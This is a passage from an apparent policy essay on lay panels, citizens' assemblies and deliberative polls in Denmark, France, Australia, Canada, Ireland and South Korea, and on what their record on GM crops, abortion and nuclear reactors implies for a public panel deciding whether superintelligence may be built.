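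More than a third of these legislators had attended a conference, which is impressive, but members interested in the conferences were probably more likely to return the survey, so the share among all members may be lower. The 13% is harder to interpret, because politicians may not remember where an idea came from and have little reason to credit a lay panel for their laws. Still, if the panels had regularly changed parliament's decisions, more members would presumably have noticed.

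Part of the problem was practical. According to Heierbacher, some of the board's reports reached parliament years before it took up the issue, and others arrived a few months after it had decided. Parliament rarely requested projects, and its members seldom attended meetings about the results. A panel on superintelligence could easily have the same timing problem, since AI might change considerably between the panel's first weekend and its final report.

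Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment. A survey can't settle whether panels ought to have more power, but it does suggest that Danish panels had only a supporting role in practice. Joss also thought participation was more likely to be effective when it was connected to a strong and articulate civil society. The 1987 conference fits this view well, since environmental groups and trade unions had public money to campaign on gene technology and so could keep pressing parliament after the panel ended.

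### How the board lost its funding

A 1995 law gave the board strong formal protection from political interference. The board chose its own subjects and methods, and members of parliament could not sit on its governing body. But parliament set the board's grant in each year's budget.

The board took a large budget cut in 2001 and nearly closed in 2002. The new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, had attacked a "tyranny of experts" in his New Year's speech, and his government's list of committees to abolish originally included the board, even though the board was best known for letting lay people question experts. It survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, the board had last held a consensus conference in 2005, as part of an externally funded European project, and had no plans for another. It had therefore largely given up consensus conferences, its most famous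 method, before it lost its grant.

In November 2011, the parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research. They covered part of the cost by ending the grant to the Danish Board of Technology, according to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to abolish the board. The grant had been 10.5 million kroner in 2011, or 3.5% of the increase.

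The minister responsible, Morten Østergaard, wrote in *Svar på L 79* (2012) that closing the board was a necessary change of priorities and not a criticism of its work. In *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the parliamentary committee praised the board's independence and impartiality but recommended passing the bill unchanged.

The board objected in *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011) that the grant had allowed it to start projects without influence from interested parties. It also pointed out that it had signed European Union contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011, so closing it might not save money overall. It asked for an international evaluation instead. EPTA (2011), the network of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments, protested in an open letter to the Danish parliament.

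In June 2012 the board became a private non-profit foundation with no dedicated state funding, and it had to compete for contracts. The foundation is still active and, according to EPTA's *Denmark*, took the name Democracy X in 2024. Its staff's expertise could therefore survive the board's closure, but Denmark no longer had a publicly funded body legally required to assess technology and inform parliament.

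EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* links the change to a growing divide between left and right that had reduced parliament's demand for independent assessments. This may explain why the board had few defenders, but the parties that closed it came from both sides. The board was widely respected, but that did not protect it when every party had something else to spend the money on.

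An advisory panel on superintelligence would be just as easy to close. A government that expected the panel to say no could let its funding lapse before it met, without having to attack it or reject its advice. Private funding would bring a different risk, because AI companies would be among those most likely to pay for the panel. The new Danish foundation planned rules to keep its work independent of its funders, but a panel deciding whether its funder could build superintelligence would need much stricter ones.

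Closing a panel would achieve less if the law prohibited superintelligence until a panel had approved it. Parliament could repeal that law too, but it would have to do so openly.

### A Danish panel on superintelligence

The public hearing is the part of the Danish model most worth copying. Representatives of an AI company would have to answer questions written by ordinary people, in front of rival experts and the press. Members could ask again if the first answer was evasive. The environmental economists Blok studied had to defend assumptions they usually took for granted, and the company would similarly have to defend its definition of "safe".

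The rest of the Danish model is less suitable for authorizing superintelligence. A panel of 11 or 15 people is too small to show whether a divided public agrees to it, and writing a joint text may hide how much the members disagree. The Danish cases also give little evidence that a panel could restrain a government that wanted to go ahead. In the clearest case, the panel advised a parliament that was already cautious about how to spend its own research money. Private companies pay for much of the most advanced AI development, so a similar decision about public funding would hardly slow them.

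Other countries may also find it hard to reproduce the trust Danish panels relied on. Horst and Irwin trace this trust to a nineteenth-century tradition of popular education and to a strong sense of national identity, which allowed lay people to speak for the common good. People affected by superintelligence would live in every country and share no such identity.

A parliament could still use the hearing without giving a small panel the final word. It could have an assembly of 100 or more people question the experts in public shortly before parliament votes on whether to grant permission, then publish the results of the assembly's secret ballot with its members' reasons. Legislators would have the evidence when they voted, and anyone who had watched the hearing could judge whether they had taken it seriously.

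## Consensus conferences on biotechnology and nanotechnology in other countries

By the end of 1999, organisers outside Denmark had held at least 19 consensus conferences, often in countries that had no body like the Danish Board of Technology to take a panel's report to parliament. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) counts 12 on genetic technologies, ten of them on genetically modified (GM) crops and food. South Korea held one on GM food in 1998 and another on cloning in 1999.

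Most of the food conferences took place between 1996 and 1999, as American GM maize and soya reached the world market. The Danish board had wanted citizens to assess a technology while its future was still open, but by 1996 companies had made the main technical and commercial decisions about GM crops, and people were arguing about food already in the shops. Marris and Joly suspect that governments turned to lay panels because their usual procedures had failed to end the argument.

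### Britain, 1994

Britain's first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, had no government sponsor with a decision to make. The Science Museum in London hosted it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds research in the field, paid for it.

More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers, and 16 got a place. The Independent reported that the organisers picked them at random. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a steering committee selected them to form a cross-section by age, gender, education, region and interest in the subject. Both accounts could be true if the committee drew names at random within those categories.

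Campaign groups accused the organisers of belonging to the pro-GM lobby and manipulating the panel. To prove its independence, the panel excluded everyone connected with the steering committee from the drafting, including the panel's own facilitator. The panel's eight-page report made several policy recommendations, but the Open University found nothing particularly innovative in it and calls such statements "rather bland". It attributes the blandness to the need for agreement, since 16 people are unlikely to agree on anything radical.

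The research council's chief executive promised to take the findings into account in funding discussions, according to Times Higher Education. The Open University judged the effect on policy "negligible". The organisers had mainly wanted to try out the format, and no decision on plant biotechnology depended on the panel's answer.

### France, 1998

France had a parliamentary technology office, OPECST, and its government asked for the conference. If panels abroad had little influence mainly because their countries lacked such an office, the French panel should have had much more influence than the British one.

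The dispute began in June 1996, when France was the only member of the European Union to vote for approving a GM maize sold by Novartis, and the European Commission approved it anyway. The French government then allowed people to sell and eat the maize but not to grow it, which angered both sides. At a press conference in November 1997, a newly elected government authorised farmers to grow the maize and announced a public debate on GM crops. It promised not to approve any GM plants other than maize until the debate was over. Eight campaign groups called this a *fait accompli*.

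Marris and Joly interviewed people involved in the dispute. The senior civil servants behind the conference saw it as a convenient way out of an impasse. It gave the government a respectable reason to delay and might convince the United States that French reluctance to import GM crops reflected public opinion rather than protectionism.

The organisers had six months to prepare, about half the time the Danish board considered necessary, and held the conference in June 1998, during the football World Cup in France. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who ran it, was already conducting his own inquiry into GM crops. His steering committee had seven academics and no representatives of campaign groups or companies. It hired a marketing agency to recruit the 15 panel members because it feared that newspaper advertisements would attract people planted by pressure groups. The panel had to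 choose its witnesses from experts Le Déaut had already interviewed. Several environmental groups refused to take part.

The members were less docile than either side had expected, and interrupted their teachers when they strayed from the question. They questioned 27 experts and spent 20 hours writing their report, which observers summarised as "yes but". The panel accepted GM crops if the government met conditions including reliable labelling, places for representatives of society in the regulatory system, new liability laws and more public research on ecological risks. It also wanted developers to stop using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers. Some members thought a moratorium advisable until the government had met the conditions. Representatives of the biotechnology companies seemed relieved that the panel hadn't gone further.

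Le Déaut submitted his own report eight days after the panel presented its conclusions, so the panel can't have changed much in it. He agreed with most of the panel's recommendations and cited them where they supported him. He disagreed on two points, including the marker genes, where he wanted to ban some and assess the others case by case.

The government announced its policy a month later. It approved two more types of GM maize, imposed a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that could spread their genes to wild plants, and promised better labelling. It would assess the marker genes case by case. The government never replied to the panel directly. Marris and Joly find the policy essentially the same as that of November 1997, and conclude that the conference added legitimacy to a cautious policy that some in government had opposed.

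The panel may have had more influence later. In June 1999, despite the risk to trade with the United States, France led a call for the European Union to suspend new approvals of GM crops, and the EU in effect did so. A government that had only wanted to look responsive would have had little reason to take that risk. But campaigners, voters and supermarkets were also pressing for caution, and the panel had been less hostile to GM crops than many of them.

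A court had a quicker effect than the panel. In September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended permission to grow the Novartis maize after several environmental groups appealed. With the law uncertain, farmers planted only 74 hectares of GM maize in 1999.

### Three panels in one month

In March 1999, separate panels in Australia, Canada and Denmark considered GM food. They were an unplanned version of the parallel panels discussed earlier, but with different briefings and in different countries.

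The Australian Consumers' Association initiated the Australian conference, and the Australian Museum brought the panel together. A market research company recruited 14 members through newspaper advertisements. Breckenridge and Hoeppel (2003), in *Involving the Public in the Canadian Biotechnology Policy Process*, report that the steering committee chose a facilitator who would get involved in the discussion rather than a more neutral candidate. An outside evaluator considered this choice essential to the quality of the debate. He didn't test whether it also affected the verdict, the risk that Spada and Vreeland's experiment revealed.

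The Australian panel wanted no new commercial releases of GM food, and no unlabelled imports, until the country had an independent Gene Technology Office, according to newDemocracy. CSIRO (1999), the national science agency and one of the conference's sponsors, welcomed the report as "sensible, well-considered and valuable for Australian science".

The government later introduced a Gene Technology Bill that set up a national regulator and a community consultative group. A committee of the Parliament of Australia cited the lay panel when it examined the bill, including the panel's view that more consumer representation was "absolutely necessary". The committee also recommended an independent public information campaign, much like one the panel had requested. Legislators had therefore read the report, but they may have acted the same way without it, because other witnesses had made similar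 requests.

The University of Calgary convened the Canadian panel. Its 15 members had each answered a newspaper advertisement with a one-page letter about their interest in the subject, so the selection process probably favoured people comfortable writing one. According to The Western Producer's *Suggestions for safer biotech* (1999), the panel wanted public participation to be continuous and the national biotechnology advisory committee to be independent, government-funded and representative of everyone affected.

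The organisers sent the panel's report to seven federal ministries, which left it unclear who should reply. Four years later, critics still complained that the advisory committee, part of the industry ministry, wasn't independent. Greenpeace and the Council of Canadians had boycotted its consultations.

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared the three conferences and concluded that the model "travels well", meaning it works in different countries and cultures. That seems true of the procedure, since all three panels produced a usable report.

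The Australian and Canadian panels both wanted an independent public body with a wide range of members, and both thought the public had too little say. The French panel had asked for something similar nine months earlier. The Australians agreed on a halt to new releases in the meantime, while only some of the French members wanted a moratorium.

This agreement is weaker evidence about public opinion than it looks. The three panels of March 1999 had only 43 members in total, counting the 14 that Participedia lists for Denmark. The format may also have produced some of the agreement. Marris and Joly observe that consensus conferences typically end with conditions for developing a technology and seldom with a verdict for or against it. People who disagree about GM food can still agree that somebody independent should supervise it, and the same could happen with superintelligence.

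More panels would give stronger evidence if they were independent. If each panel were equally likely to answer yes or no, three would all agree 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, but six would do so only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time. But if members of different panels could talk to each other before voting, an argument that persuaded one panel could spread to the rest.

### Nanotechnology in the United States

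Lay panels in the United States also considered nanotechnology, the engineering of materials measured in billionths of a metre. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, about 15 conferences on all subjects were held in the country as part of research on public deliberation. North Carolina State University ran ten of them, including two on nanotechnology, in a project supported by the National Science Foundation. Such research can show how people deliberate, but it doesn't oblige any agency to act on their recommendations.

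In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, Scheufele (2011) questioned the revival of consensus conferences for emerging technologies and argued that public meetings may not be the best way to involve the public in science policy.

### Why the panels had so little effect

Bad timing partly explains why some panels had little effect on policy. The British panel of 1994 reported when nobody needed an answer, and the French panel reported after the government had made its most important decision. Britain's second consensus conference, on radioactive waste in 1999, supports this explanation. The Open University says the conference addressed some of the lessons of the first, including the need to choose a timely subject and get a political commitment to take the panel seriously, and had a much greater effect on policy. However, the organisers had changed several things at once, so timing may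 not be the only reason for the improvement.

The choice of convener also matters, since a museum or a university can't change the law. But a powerful convener is clearly not enough. In France the government started the process and a parliamentary office, OPECST, ran it, yet policy hardly changed in the short term. OPECST had insisted that ministers stay out of the organisation, which protected the panel from interference but also allowed ministers to treat the report as someone else's responsibility.

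Dryzek and Tucker (2008) put more weight on political culture in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, which compares conferences on GM food in three countries. They found that Denmark used panels to integrate citizens into policymaking, while France used them as a tool of management. In the United States, where outside groups are free to lobby but the state does little to include them, panels served as a form of advocacy. The French organisers' statements fit this account. OPECST repeatedly stressed that the panel didn't represent the population and that elected politicians would decide. The organisers called the event a "citizens' conference" because the name "consensus conference" was unacceptable in France, where people thought it implied manipulation.

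One or two conferences per country are too few to separate the effect of a nation's political traditions from that of the particular government, subject and year. Culture is a tempting explanation because it can fit almost any result. But Britain's political culture can't have changed much between 1994 and 1999, and the effect of its conferences apparently did.

*Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics*, a comparison of panels on GM food in six countries, found that the lay members tended to be cautious, while governing elites were more often "Promethean", or confident that technology would solve problems. If policy seldom follows the panels, the elites who paid for them may have had other reasons to do so. The least flattering explanation is that they wanted good publicity. According to Levidow, sponsors variously hoped to educate the public, counter "extremist" views, gauge attitudes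 and manage conflict. He thinks the events assumed that agricultural biotechnology was progress and turned deeper disagreements into questions about regulation.

The French case supports much of this. The government announced the debate and the approval of the maize together, and Le Déaut could quote the panel when it agreed with him and overrule it otherwise. But public relations can't fully explain these conferences, because a sponsor who wants publicity takes a risk by letting strangers question experts in front of the press. The Australian panel, for example, asked for a halt that biotechnology companies can't have welcomed.

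The simplest explanation is that, in most of these cases, no authority had both a decision still to make and an obligation to answer the panel. This applies to the university projects as well as the French government. It would also be the easiest problem to fix for superintelligence, at least in principle. Before a panel met, the law could name the body that must reply, set a deadline and forbid approval in the meantime.

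### Whether influence on debate is enough

Defenders of the panels can object that changing a law is too narrow a test. Goodin and Dryzek's *Deliberative Impacts* studies the wider "uptake" of mini-publics in politics. A panel is still useful if it informs public debate or changes how officials approach a subject.

France provides the best evidence for this view. Ahead of the conference, new campaign groups and coalitions appeared, food retailers took clearer positions, and the main public institute for agricultural research published its first dossier on GM crops. The government later funded research on effects that regulators had treated as acceptable or irrelevant, including social and economic consequences and changes in farming practices. Marris and Joly think the experts and politicians learned more from the process than the citizens did.

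Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since GM food was already a major controversy. In focus groups that Marris and Joly ran, members of the public were essentially unaware of the conference, and some took this as a sign that the government had never wanted a real debate.

Influence of this kind would still be useful for superintelligence, since regulators might adopt a panel's conditions years later. But it is a poor substitute for the power to refuse when the choice is whether to build the technology at all. Levidow found that participatory events helped hold governments to account for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the choice to develop them.

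The French conference delayed the approval of some GM crops, mostly before it met. From November 1997 until the summer of 1998, the government approved no GM crops other than maize because it had promised to wait for the debate. That promise restrained the industry more visibly than any of the panel's recommendations did, and it would have done so whoever sat on the panel. It expired as soon as the panel reported, and the government was then free to choose which recommendations to follow.

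## Irish citizens' assemblies and the referendums that followed

The Irish government promised to reply to its citizens' assemblies, and any recommendation to change the Constitution could take effect only after a vote by the whole electorate. The consensus conferences on biotechnology in Britain, France and Canada had neither a promised reply nor a public vote. Between 2012 and 2024 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up six assemblies. One recommended same-sex marriage and another recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved both. Voters rejected three other proposals that had started in assemblies, one in 2015 and two in 2024.

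### Who can stop the process

The Citizens' Assembly website describes the first four steps below, and the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) describes the last two.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government proposes an assembly, and both houses of parliament set its question | The government, by not proposing one, or parliament |
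| 2 | The members hear evidence and vote | Nobody: even a vote for no change is only advice |
| 3 | A parliamentary committee usually reviews the report | Nobody formally, though the committee can advise against it |
| 4 | The government decides whether to hold a referendum and writes the wording | The government |
| 5 | Parliament passes a bill to amend the Constitution | Parliament |
| 6 | The people vote | A majority of those voting |

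The government therefore has two chances to stop a proposal, and the Taoiseach (the prime minister) also nominates the assembly's chair, who breaks ties. The members have no veto. When the first assembly voted 57% to 43% against shortening the president's term, the government left the term unchanged, but it could have gone ahead with the proposal. Recommendations that need only an ordinary law don't go to a referendum, so the government and parliament decide those.

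### Marriage and abortion

The first assembly, the Constitutional Convention, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. Irish Politics Forum's *Outcome of the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2015) reports that 79% of its members supported same-sex marriage in 2013, a figure that includes politicians as well as ordinary citizens. The government accepted the recommendation in December 2013, and the referendum passed in May 2015 with 62.1% of the vote.

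The next assembly, which ran from 2016 to 2018, had 99 citizens and a chair but no politicians. It spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the Constitution in 1983 to reinforce the ban on abortion. The members voted in secret in April 2017, after rewording some of the ballot papers. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) recorded a vote of 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full. Members then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 for a new provision letting parliament legislate on abortion.

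The next day, 64% of them supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The count was 52 to 29, with six members preferring not to state an opinion, according to Her.ie. Of the 52, 25 wanted a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 23 wanted 22 weeks and four wanted no limit. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved repeal on a turnout of 64%, according to Ipsos MRBI's *Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018).

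The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66.4% can't be compared directly, because they come from votes on different questions. The 64% was for abortion without restriction, while the referendum was about removing the clause, which 87% of the assembly had voted against keeping in full. A better comparison for the 64% is an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, in which only 52% of voters favoured abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The assembly was therefore about 20 points more liberal than the voters on the clause and 12 points more liberal on abortion without restriction. Chance could account for a gap of about ten points in a group of 81. The rest could come from what members learned or from who agreed to serve, and the votes alone can't show which.

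### Three proposals that voters rejected

On the day of the marriage referendum, Irish voters also rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, by 73.1% to 26.9% (The Journal, 2015). Gallagher (2017), in *On the same-sex marriage and presidential age referendums*, calls the 26.9% the lowest Yes vote in any Irish referendum up to then.

The Convention barely supported lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, a side issue that came up while members were discussing the president's term. The Convention on the Constitution (2013) recorded 50% for it and 47% against. That same weekend, 94% wanted citizens to have a say in nominating presidential candidates. The government put the age change to a referendum but rejected the nomination proposal, which would have weakened politicians' control over who could stand.

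The 2024 referendums followed an assembly on gender equality that voted in April 2021. One of its subjects was Article 41.2 of the Constitution, which refers to a woman's "duties in the home". The Citizens' Assembly (2023) reports that 94% of members wanted to change the article. They then chose between two gender-neutral replacements. One recognised the principle of valuing and supporting care. The other, which won by 72 votes to 17, obliged the State to "take reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community.

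The government's amendment said instead that the State "shall strive to support" the care that family members give one another. This left out care in the wider community and softened the duty, bringing the text closer to the option members had rejected. According to CIVICUS, it also departed from what the parliamentary committee had proposed. Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach, defended the change, doubting that "reasonable measures" was any stronger and warning that putting too much in the Constitution would let courts decide how to spend public money (The Irish Times, *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens' Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment*, 2024). But Verfassungsblog (2024) describes the assembly's recommendation as an attempt to give carers rights enforceable in court, so he was objecting to its main purpose.

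A second amendment would have extended the constitutional definition of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships". The assembly had voted 87 to 1 to protect family life outside marriage, but had not proposed that phrase. Voters rejected both amendments, although most forecasts were for two Yes votes. Democracy International reports that 67.7% voted against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4%.

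In an Electoral Commission survey, 38% of those who voted No in the family referendum said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. Ipsos B&A's *Referendum Voter Survey* (2024) warns that the survey included too few No voters, probably because they were more likely to refuse to take part, so the 38% may not be representative of all No voters.

The government also rushed, approving the proposals 13 weeks before polling day and setting the date only 44 days ahead. The Electoral Commission has since recommended at least 16 weeks for the first step and 60 days for the second.

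It is unclear whether the assembly's own wording would have passed. The opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald said she would hold both votes again with that wording, according to eolas Magazine. Varadkar thought the government had failed to convince people that they needed a referendum at all. The change of wording explains the defeat on care better than it explains the defeat on the family, where the assembly and the government broadly agreed and two-thirds of voters still said no.

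| Proposal | Support in the assembly | Yes vote in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (2015) | 79% | 62.1% |
| Lower age for presidential candidates (2015) | 50% | 26.9% |
| Repeal of the abortion clause (2018) | 87% against keeping it in full | 66.4% |
| Recognition of families outside marriage (2024) | 98.9% | 32.3% |
| Support for care (2024) | 80.9%, for a stronger duty | 26.1% |

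In all five cases, support for change was at least 17 points higher among assembly members than among voters. Some of this gap is to be expected, because governments mostly hold referendums on changes that an assembly has supported, which will include some that its members liked unusually well. Five cases with different wordings also can't establish a rule. Still, if an Irish-style assembly approved superintelligence by 60% to 40%, it would be unwise to assume that the country would agree.

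### Unused recommendations and improper recruits

The Convention made 40 recommendations, most of which never reached the voters. Irish Politics Forum estimated that about 18 needed a referendum. By late May 2015 the government had rejected five recommendations and had not responded to at least 15 others, although it had promised to answer each report within four months. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention on the Constitution*, the last replies came in January 2016. By then the government had accepted six changes to the Constitution and held votes on two. It had promised a third vote in 2015, on lowering the voting age to 16, but Participedia notes that this vote never took place.

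Some recommendations took effect slowly. The Convention voted 97% in favour of an independent electoral commission, which Ireland set up in February 2023, about a decade after the Convention began.

The most embarrassing fault was discovered in early 2018, after a weekend when the assembly voted on how Ireland should run its referendums. Recruiters from the polling company RED C were supposed to find members by knocking on doors, but a random check by the assembly's staff found that one recruiter had instead phoned people suggested by friends and family. Seven of these recruits had voted that weekend. The Citizens' Assembly (2018) announced that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions, including one where the recorded majority was only 52%.

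The seven had attended no other meeting, so they did not affect the abortion votes. But some of those votes were close enough for seven people to change the result. If seven of the 50 members who wanted to replace or amend the abortion clause had voted the other way, that side would have lost by 43 to 46.

High turnover had made the fault more likely. Organisers replaced 53 members after the first meeting, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, and the recruiter was filling vacancies over Christmas. Organisers now write to randomly chosen households instead.

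That doesn't protect an assembly from other kinds of influence. In 2023 The Journal asked about a claim that the advisory group for the assembly on drugs might steer the assembly's members. One of the group's seven members had publicly called for decriminalising drugs for personal use.

### Influence or political cover

It is hard to tell whether the assemblies changed the results of the marriage and abortion referendums or made it safer for politicians to support changes the public already wanted. The best evidence concerns abortion. *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (McShane, 2018) describes a survey of 3,779 voters leaving polling stations. Interviewers asked some of them whether they had heard of the Citizens' Assembly, and tested those who had with true-or-false statements about it.

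Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) found in *The death of conservative Ireland?* that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, and concluded that Ireland's experiments had a real effect on policy. The political scientist Jane Suiter wrote in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (LSE British Politics and Policy, 2018) that people who felt they fully understood the issues were more likely to vote Yes in both the marriage and abortion referendums.

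However, a survey taken on a single day can't show that knowing about the assembly changed anyone's vote. People who already supported repeal had more reason to follow an assembly that was recommending it. The researchers were also not entirely detached. David Farrell led the academic team that advised the Convention, and Suiter, who also worked on the 2020 analysis, was on that team.

Voters' accounts suggest that the assembly persuaded very few of them. In the exit poll, 75% said they had always known how they would vote, and 12% said they had decided during the campaign. Another 8% mentioned the case of Savita Halappanavar, who died in 2012 after a hospital refused her an abortion. Only 1% said they had decided after the Citizens' Assembly. Even if all of them would otherwise have voted No, repeal would still have won by about 31 points. People may not remember what influenced them, and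 some could have picked up the assembly's arguments from the news without knowing their source. But this unrecognized influence would have to be very large to account for the majority.

Irish society had also been changing for decades. Elkink and colleagues found that age and church attendance mattered most to how people voted. Weekly attendance had fallen from 90% in 1973 to 30% among voters in 2018. Support for repeal was 88% among voters under 25 and 41% among those 65 or over.

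The assembly probably had more effect on politicians than on voters. When a government led by the centre-right party Fine Gael proposed a very limited abortion law in 2013, several of its own members of parliament resigned and founded a rival party. The next Fine Gael government could point to an assembly of 99 citizens that had studied the question and recommended going much further. Fine Gael and its main rival, Fianna Fáil, both allowed their members a free vote. Without the assembly, a referendum might have come years later or offered a narrower change. If so, the political cover it gave was a considerable effect, although this can't be tested. The referendum defeats of 2015 and 2024 fit this reading, since they show that an assembly can help put a proposal on the ballot without persuading people to vote for it.

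### The proposed assembly on AI

In December 2025, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report. It repeated the call in June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, a party in government. In the party's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he urged the government to act.

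The government chose other forums. In October it planned a committee of ministers on the regulation and effects of AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, also announced a forum on AI in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). The parliamentary committee was meanwhile finishing its third report amid allegations that some members wanted to weaken it (Brennan, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, 2026). In early November, nearly a year after the committee's first request, Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly.

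The closest Ireland has come to a citizens' assembly on AI is six youth juries, which had 48 members between them. The National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026) says the jurors wanted to keep a moratorium on new data centres until there were strong environmental safeguards. An assembly on AI is therefore still at the first step of the Irish sequence, where the government can stop it by doing nothing.

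### Using the Irish sequence for superintelligence

In Ireland, the assembly studies the question and prepares a proposal, and the electorate authorizes or rejects it. This avoids the main difficulty with letting a panel consent for everyone else, because citizens who distrust the panel can vote against its advice, as they did in 2015. British Columbia had already held a referendum on an assembly's proposal, though it didn't pass.

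Each step in the Irish process makes change harder, which would protect an existing ban on superintelligence. If there were no ban, a government that supported development could let it go ahead by never starting the process.

A government that controls the wording of the referendum could weaken the assembly's conditions. Suppose an assembly approved superintelligence only if outside inspectors had confirmed it was safe. The government could put a vaguer condition on the ballot and still say that the assembly had recommended it. One remedy would be to require the referendum to use the assembly's text, or to recall the members to vote on any changes. The government could still explain publicly why it disagreed with the assembly.

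Voters would also know much less about superintelligence than Irish voters knew about abortion in 2018, when most had long held firm opinions and few needed an expert to explain what was at stake. "Safe and controllable" would be at least as hard to explain as "durable relationships". The Electoral Commission told voters in 2024 that the courts would eventually interpret that phrase, but it had to stay neutral and so could not say which relationships would count. A similar body would struggle to say which AI systems would count as safe, especially if the experts disagreed. The assembly could help by setting out what evidence would satisfy each condition, and its reasons might matter more to voters than the abortion assembly's did, because fewer people would have made up their minds.

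About 13 months passed between the assembly's vote and the referendum for abortion, 25 for marriage and 35 for family and care. An assembly's judgment of a particular AI system could be badly out of date after even 13 months. It would be safer for the assembly to recommend tests that any system must pass, and to meet again shortly before the referendum to hear whether the evidence had changed.

Finally, Irish voters were deciding mainly about Irish law, and they could change their minds, as they did 35 years after adopting the Eighth Amendment. A vote to permit superintelligence would affect every country and might be irreversible. One country's refusal would not stop a company from building it in another, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, has no national referendum. Assemblies can include some outsiders. The Irish assembly on drugs had 15 foreign nationals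 among its 99 members, but they all lived in Ireland, and only Irish citizens can vote on changing the Constitution.

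## Panels with promised or legal power over the decision

Irish governments promised their assemblies a reply, and a few governments elsewhere have promised more. In 2017 South Korea's president promised to follow a panel's decision on two nuclear reactors. France's president promised to pass on a climate panel's proposals "without filter". British Columbia guaranteed a referendum before its assembly had recommended anything, and Mongolia required a deliberative poll before parliament could change certain parts of the constitution. None of these panels could make law, so the outcome depended on the exact commitment and how easily politicians could get out of it.

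### South Korea's vote on two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The nuclear regulator had approved them the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. Participedia reports that the builders had finished almost 29% of the work and spent $1.4 billion. Critics objected to the money and jobs that would be lost, so Moon handed the question to a deliberative poll. The operator suspended work for three months, at an expected cost of about $88 million.

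Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, report that Moon promised to accept the panel's result unconditionally. Legally, the panel could only make a recommendation, so its power over the decision depended on his promise.

A committee of nine ran the process. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had each reviewed the list of candidates for the committee and named the people they wanted to exclude, a check that other organisers could copy. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people, and 5,981 (30%) were willing to take part. The median in the OECD data is 4%, although it is easier to say yes to an interviewer than to answer a letter. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) traces the next step, a random draw of 500 people, to a German method for choosing nuclear waste sites. The draw took account of people's age, sex and opinions on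 the reactors, so the panel had an attitude quota. In the end, 471 people voted.

Members had about a month to prepare. Each side wrote one chapter of the members' 70-page briefing book, and the committee reversed the order of the chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the figures, but nobody checked the arguments. After a series of video lectures, the members met for three days in October. In each of four sessions, they heard both sides and then talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, with each group agreeing on one question for each side. Many complained that an hour was too short. It gave each person about six minutes, less the time the group spent writing its questions.

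In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop building them. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* gives the margin of error as 3.6 points, so the majority was probably not due to sampling chance. But 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in general, while 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted to rely on it more.

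*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 members were undecided when the final three days began and about 13 when they ended. Most of those who made up their minds chose to finish the reactors. The winning margin was about 90 votes, so those three days may have decided the result, even after a month of reading and lectures.

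The format doesn't seem to favour nuclear power. Japan held a deliberative poll on its energy goals in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, and Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly.

### What Moon's promise was worth

Moon accepted the result within days and asked the people who had supported his pledge to "respect and accept" the recommendation, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The government followed both parts of the panel's answer by letting construction resume and publishing a plan to cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. No Danish or Irish government had so openly given up its own policy because a panel disagreed.

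Huang and colleagues are less impressed, arguing that neither answer would have hurt Moon. A vote to stop would have endorsed his pledge, while a vote to continue gave him an excuse to drop it. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an essay by a supporter of the pledge, argues that an elected president should have carried out the pledge himself. A government can easily promise to obey a panel when it can tolerate either answer, but one that considered superintelligence vital to its economy or security would find it much harder to accept a panel's refusal to authorize it.

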